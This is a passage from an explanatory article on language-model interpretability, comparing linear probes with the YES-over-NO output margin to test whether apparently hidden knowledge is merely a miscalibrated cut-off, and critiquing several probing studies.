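where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. Villuri and colleagues measured d as 1.72, which gives an AUC of 0.888 and a best accuracy of 80.5%, almost exactly what they found. As with the medical model that missed hazards, accuracies give the fairest comparison. The answers were right 50.0% of the time, the corrected margin 81.0% and the probe 89.8%. Moving the cut-off thus closed 31 of the roughly 40 points between the answers and the probe.

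Four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted number, reducing the offset from 4.64 to 0.01 and raising accuracy to 81.4%. The margin's AUC barely changed on these questions, from 0.880 to 0.893. The ranking of individual questions by margin changed more, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins before and after. Still, the examples mainly corrected the balance between YES and NO and did little to help the model distinguish valid from invalid conclusions. This leaves open whether four examples with random labels, which lowered other models' accuracy only slightly, would have worked as well.

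GPT-3's 49.4% on the Word-in-Context test could also come from a badly placed cut-off, even if the model ranked the questions well.

Letting the smallest model reason in writing raised its accuracy to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added some computation.

Training the model to please users did not cause its bias towards YES. The base version of the smallest model, from before this training, already had an offset of 2.6 and answered almost everything with YES. The base version of the model with 4 billion weights had an offset close to zero.

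### Correcting for a biased prompt

Brown and colleagues were already correcting such biases when GPT-3 appeared, using the word "Answer:". Zhao and others developed a more general correction in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They found that few-shot prompts bias a model towards labels that are frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and common tokens. For example, if the prompt ends with a negative review, the model may favour "Negative" whatever the next review says.

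Their method measures this lean with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", then adjusts the scores so that this input favours no answer. In an invented example, a model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and gives a real review 0.6 for positive and 0.4 for negative. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 for negative, so the corrected label is negative. With two labels, this is the same as subtracting the margin for "N/A" from the margin for every other input, which moves the cut-off.

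The method needs no labelled questions, but it failed on the logic task. It raised accuracy only to 55.9%, because different placeholders gave estimates of the offset that varied by two standard deviations. The offset evidently depended on real premises and conclusions in the prompt.

Villuri and colleagues also got 81.0% by putting the cut-off at the median margin. This needs no labelled questions either, but it relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. If only 10% were valid, a median cut-off would still make half of the answers YES, so at least 40% of all answers would be wrong.

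The correction also has to suit the wording of the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues took the cut-off from one phrasing and applied it to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% if their offsets differed by two standard deviations. In a larger experiment, they varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), and above an offset of about 2 it was no better than chance. The quality of the ranking varied much less, so much of the sensitivity to wording in this task came from the cut-off.

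### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, the margin and the probe can distinguish three cases:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | Move the cut-off or add solved examples |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | Read or change the activations |
| Absent | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | None |

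The remedies assume the prompt stays much the same. A very different prompt changes the activations, so it might bring a concealed property into the answer or start a calculation that the first prompt did not. "Absent" also means only that a linear probe found nothing.

Real results can be mixed. The smallest model's verdicts on the logic questions were mostly miscalibrated, but the probe's AUC was still 0.076 higher than the margin's. In the larger models, the difference shrank to about 0.01 and was barely statistically significant. The model with 4 billion weights got 82 questions wrong, and the probe got 63% of those right. Over all the questions, the probe was right on 95.0% and the model on 93.2%, so the probe must also have got about 30 questions wrong that the model got right.

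To check that the method does not find hidden verdicts everywhere, Villuri and colleagues built a second task in which plausibility could not help. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position was the true end of another path of the same length, so the position itself gave no clue, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES:

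| Moves | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.587 | 0.704 |

Neither measurement found much on the longer paths, which is consistent with the model being unable to follow the moves without writing them down. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't create a verdict the model hasn't computed.

The results on the shorter paths fit less well with the claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits. There the probe scores 0.20 above guessing and the margin only 0.09, so less than half of the signal reaches the output. For the same model on the logic questions, the figures are 0.46 and 0.39. On the shorter paths, where plausibility could not help and the model could only partly do the task, more of what the probe found failed to reach the output.

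One result fits none of the three diagnoses. When the answers were arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one, the margin's AUC for the model with 4 billion weights fell to 0.03 with one prompt, which means the conclusions were ranked almost perfectly in the wrong order. The model could separate valid from invalid conclusions but swapped the letters, and changing the cut-off cannot correct this.

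### Clues outside the activations

Villuri and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions after auditing a more common design, in which the model writes the conclusion itself and a probe predicts whether it is right. They trained a simple classifier on ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete. When two other language models graded the answers strictly, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 for the model with 4 billion weights, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so a reader could spot many errors from the text alone.

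The labels were also a problem, because keyword grading partly measures the form of an answer, and the activations encode that form. When a program graded answers by their keywords, the probes reached 0.856, even on types of questions they had not seen, and the text features reached 0.870. This design can't establish that the activations contain information about correctness, but the results don't show that they lack it.

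*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, April 2026), a study of analogies, has a similar weakness. The researchers gave small Llama models two tasks. The rhetorical task was to find phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons that paralleled a given phrase, as "health might be wounded" parallels "life might die". The narrative task was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb as a given story. The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when the right candidates are nearer the top. If the two right candidates come first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

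| Method | Rhetorical parallels | Narrative analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, best probe | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Distance in the text only | 0.98 | not run |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that Llama encodes rhetorical structure but cannot use it when prompted. The last row suggests another explanation. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a program that uses only the distance between them does better than the probe. The probe read activations from the whole sermon, and these can encode position, whereas the prompt listed the candidates in random order to remove that clue. The prompted model therefore lacked information that the probe could use. The commercial models' scores show that a strong model can identify parallel phrases from their wording alone, but they don't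 show that Llama's activations encode anything beyond position.

The agreement on narrative analogies is also weaker evidence than it looks. When prompted, the Llama models ranked a right story above a wrong one only 45% to 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the probe ranked similar sets of candidates, its score of 0.35 would mean that it also found very little. McGovern and colleagues also had the models write a score for each candidate rather than measuring logits, so they could not tell a concealed ability from a miscalibrated one.

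### How much knowledge is hidden?

Villuri and colleagues claim that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with token probabilities and still found a large gap. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Gekhman and colleagues | Villuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recall a name | Check a conclusion against premises |
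| Models with probes | 7 to 9 billion weights | 0.6 to 8 billion weights |
| What the scores rank | Answers to the same question | Different questions |
| Best score from the outputs | Probability of judging an answer correct | Margin of YES over NO |
| Relative lead of the probe | 14% to 57% | 9% falling to 1% |
| Text-only baselines | None | Word overlap and a separate text encoder |

(The 9% and 1% come from dividing the probes' AUCs by the margins' on the logic questions.)

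The best scores from the outputs are measured in nearly the same way. In both cases, the model judges a proposed answer and the researchers compare the probabilities of two tokens. K depends only on ranking, so a misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in the factual study. Villuri and colleagues' main finding therefore doesn't account for this gap, and they did not repeat the factual experiment.

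Task difficulty probably explains more. The larger models ranked the logic conclusions almost perfectly, which left a probe little room to do better. The factual questions were much harder, and the models usually answered about one in five correctly. On the ant's shorter paths, where Qwen3-0.6B was only partly able to do the task, the probe's relative lead was 20%, within the range Gekhman and colleagues found.

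*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the gap depends on difficulty. The study used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, to count how often each name appeared in that text. On four-option questions about names that appeared only once, the 7-billion-weight model chose the right answer 54% of the time, while a linear probe for correctness scored 84%. For frequent names, the model scored 87% and the probe 82%. The 32-billion-weight model answered 68% of the rare-name questions correctly, and the probe still scored 84%. Ye and colleagues warn that the model and probe scores are not directly comparable, but the changes from rare to frequent names and from the smaller to the larger model are still informative.

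Some of the gap in the factual study may also come from an unequal comparison. The probe learned from 2,000 questions, while the model judged answers with one fixed prompt and no examples. The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three main ones. None of these corrected for how common an answer is in general, which could matter when comparing "BMW" with "Volvo Buses".

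Neither study settles how much information large models encode but leave out of their answers. The logic results come from a single recent preprint that used artificial tasks in English and did not change any activations to test what the model uses. Neither study probed a model with more than about 9 billion weights. A fairer test would use the same factual questions with larger models and include several judging prompts, solved examples, a correction for common answers and a text-only classifier. If the probe still ranked the answers much better than all of these, its lead would be much harder to attribute to a weak prompt or to the form of the answers.
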